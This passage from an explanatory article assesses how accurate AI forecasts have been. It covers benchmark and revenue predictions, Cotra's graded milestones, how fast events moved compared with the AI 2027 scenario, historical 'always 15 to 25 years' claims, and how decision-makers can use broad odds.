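The same people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not skeptical of technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts made them much more accurate, but even the median did not clearly beat the rule.

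Forecasters went on underestimating AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

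Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. That August he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Of the five forecasts he scored, three fell within his stated ranges and the other two were much too low.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
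|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

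He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. On a curve that grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

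Todd's ranking of the groups is weaker evidence than the individual scores, because company leaders usually don't give probabilities and someone has to choose which of their remarks to count. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Some experts doubt that forecasters should simply move all their AI dates earlier, Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace once will miss dozens of questions in the same direction. Twenty such misses may amount to little more than one piece of bad luck. Other experts suspect that the usual method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI, where a big idea such as "more computing power keeps producing better models" has done better. Forecasts missed in the same direction in 2022,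 2025 and 2026, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation, although those periods overlap.

### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters in one survey predicted some of AI's 2025 benchmark scores almost exactly but missed others. The survey, which Epoch AI analysed, had 421 respondents, recruited mainly through the AI Digest newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on RE-Bench, but they guessed too high on one programming benchmark (88% against an actual 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%).

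These forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath. Todd answered several months later and forecast 32%, for a date a full year after theirs. Even so, they underestimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. They had long records of benchmark scores to extrapolate from but much less data on AI's effects.

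In January 2026, Cotra, who came third in that survey, made ten predictions of a different kind. In each of five categories, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. On 13 August she graded the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
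|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player's first 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph: close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
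| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra at first announced that AI had beaten the last prediction, because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Several people replied that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra considers the prediction beaten in spirit, since she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but her written prediction specified a paper. Her 20% carries a penalty of 0.64 if the prediction came true and 0.04 if it did not, so the ruling changes her average over ten questions by 0.06. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who uses only 80% and 20% would expect an average of 0.16.

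Cotra concludes that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The number of successes supports this less clearly. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at an even rate. By then there had been two clear successes, one probable one and one ambiguous one. Her conclusion therefore depends on how easily AI passed some of the tests, especially in mathematics.

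### The pace of *AI 2027*

A scenario has no probabilities to score, but its pace can be compared with that of real events. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, comparing how fast measurable quantities moved in 2025 with how fast they moved in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario has valuations of $500 billion in June, two months after publication, but OpenAI's valuation was at that level in October, six months after publication. By this measure, events moved at about a third of the scenario's pace.

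The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on how the results are combined. Grouping them by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating the 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than direct measures of ability.

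Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on a programming benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The group judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule, although the race between companies was closer than the group had expected.

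At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32. The scenario's final year, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group shifted this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, so the slower pace is stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against his probabilities. By August 2026 progress was closer to the scenario's pace, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90% of that pace.

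### Always 15 to 25 years away

An older finding suggests that none of this matters much, because experts tend to place human-level AI a couple of decades ahead whenever they make the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala looked at 95 predictions dating back to the 1950s and found that the most common was 15 to 25 years away. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still quoted the same paper's claim about experts and non-experts, which came from a spreadsheet error.

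The clustering was weaker after the correction, but it remained. Armstrong reanalysed the data for AI Impacts and found that 36% of predictions put AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers. "Always" is therefore wrong, since almost two thirds of all the predictions fell outside even this wider range.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far in the future. That pattern would seriously discredit the predictions if it had lasted for many decades, but most of them were made within 20 years of one another. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, though they may not represent their field, since a larger survey from the 1970s suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

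Armstrong and Sotala also found that failed predictions resemble current ones. The resemblance alone proves little, because a prediction can fail only after its date has passed, so a list of failures will contain too many predictions of a short wait. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* says that if earlier methods failed, the similarity between predictions made before and after 2000 is "some mark against current methods".

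Forecasts over the past decade have departed from the old pattern of always placing advanced AI about the same number of years away. In surveys of AI researchers, the median predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in December 2024.

### After an uneventful period

A forecaster's median can move later simply because time has passed without the AI arriving, though the change may look like an excuse. The first section showed this with Kokotajlo's curve for TED-AI. The table extends that calculation through a second presidential term without TED-AI, rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100% after each term.

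| Period | Original forecast | No TED-AI by January 2029 | No TED-AI by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | | |
| To January 2033 | 35% | 49% | |
| To January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 33% | 65% |

If the first term passes without advanced AI arriving, the forecaster redistributes that term's probability, so arrival in the next term and "later, or never" both become more likely. The median moves later, but the forecaster need not admit an error, since the original forecast already gave this outcome a 72% probability.

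If the event didn't happen in the first term, that would still be mild evidence about whose forecast to trust. Suppose a colleague had given it a 5% chance in that term, compared with Kokotajlo's 28%. The colleague would have given a 95% chance to the event not happening and Kokotajlo 72%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the colleague by 95 to 72, or 57% to 43%. One term without the event is a poor reason to dismiss a forecaster who never said it was likely in that term.

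The passage of time explains only small shifts, however. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 in the nine months after *AI 2027* came out. If he had seen a 5% chance of advanced AI arriving in those months, their passing without it would have moved his median to the date by which he had originally put the chance at 52.5%, probably a few months later. Most of the shift came from a change of mind. He said in November 2025 that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project.

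### The case against relying on the odds

Sarma and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on the exact probabilities. The arrival of AGI is a one-time event, and no forecasts of it have resolved. AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, superforecasters lack expertise in AI, and no data show how to weigh one group's forecasts against the other's. The field may also disagree on what counts as evidence. For example, an AI that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

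Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on computer chips became a target for the industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI attract money and staff, which may bring it closer, but they may also provoke regulation that delays it, and then a successful warning would look like a bad forecast. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but no one will be able to score its dates if somebody does.

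Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend treating forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Officials could likewise choose AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, then plan for each. They could not tell from a 20% probability alone whether their actions could change it.

However, planners cannot prepare for everything, so they need at least rough probabilities to decide which scenarios to spend money on. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if advanced AI arrives before 2030. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 10%. Kokotajlo gives nearly 40% and Ord about 15%, for roughly comparable milestones, so it is worth buying on either forecast, even though their medians are eight years apart. At $25 million, it would be worth buying only on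 Kokotajlo's forecast.

Broad odds are useful whenever the plausible estimates all fall on the same side of a decision's threshold. They also support slow investments. Ord puts half his probability after 2038, which leaves time for a programme that takes ten years to train safety researchers. Broad odds are still vulnerable to a shared error. If every forecaster's probability is far too high, they will all wrongly favour the precaution.

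### From near milestones to late ones

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about long-term risks, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Those beliefs concerned catastrophes rather than arrival dates, but the 2025 survey found something similar for dates, as people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. If accuracy on near milestones carried over to late ones, people could give more weight to the best scorers' long-range views, but neither result shows that it does.

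Forecasters can agree about how AI will do on tests and still disagree about what the results mean. In an example from Epoch AI, Erdil's timeline is much longer than Lifland's, more because Erdil doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards high-level machine intelligence than because he expects slower progress on them. Correctly predicting next year's scores would support a forecaster's trend line, but it would not test her threshold or her estimate of the gap to a later milestone.

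Cotra does not think that the early milestones coming ahead of schedule should automatically raise her odds of extreme milestones this year. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Repeated misses in one direction can still justify revising a long-range forecast somewhat. In 2022, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2060 to about 2050 after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. That is reasonable for anyone whose AGI date depends on the rate of progress they underestimated, but someone like Erdil has less reason to revise.

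The next useful test comes in 2030, the deadline for the XPT question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 9%. If he does so by then, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.
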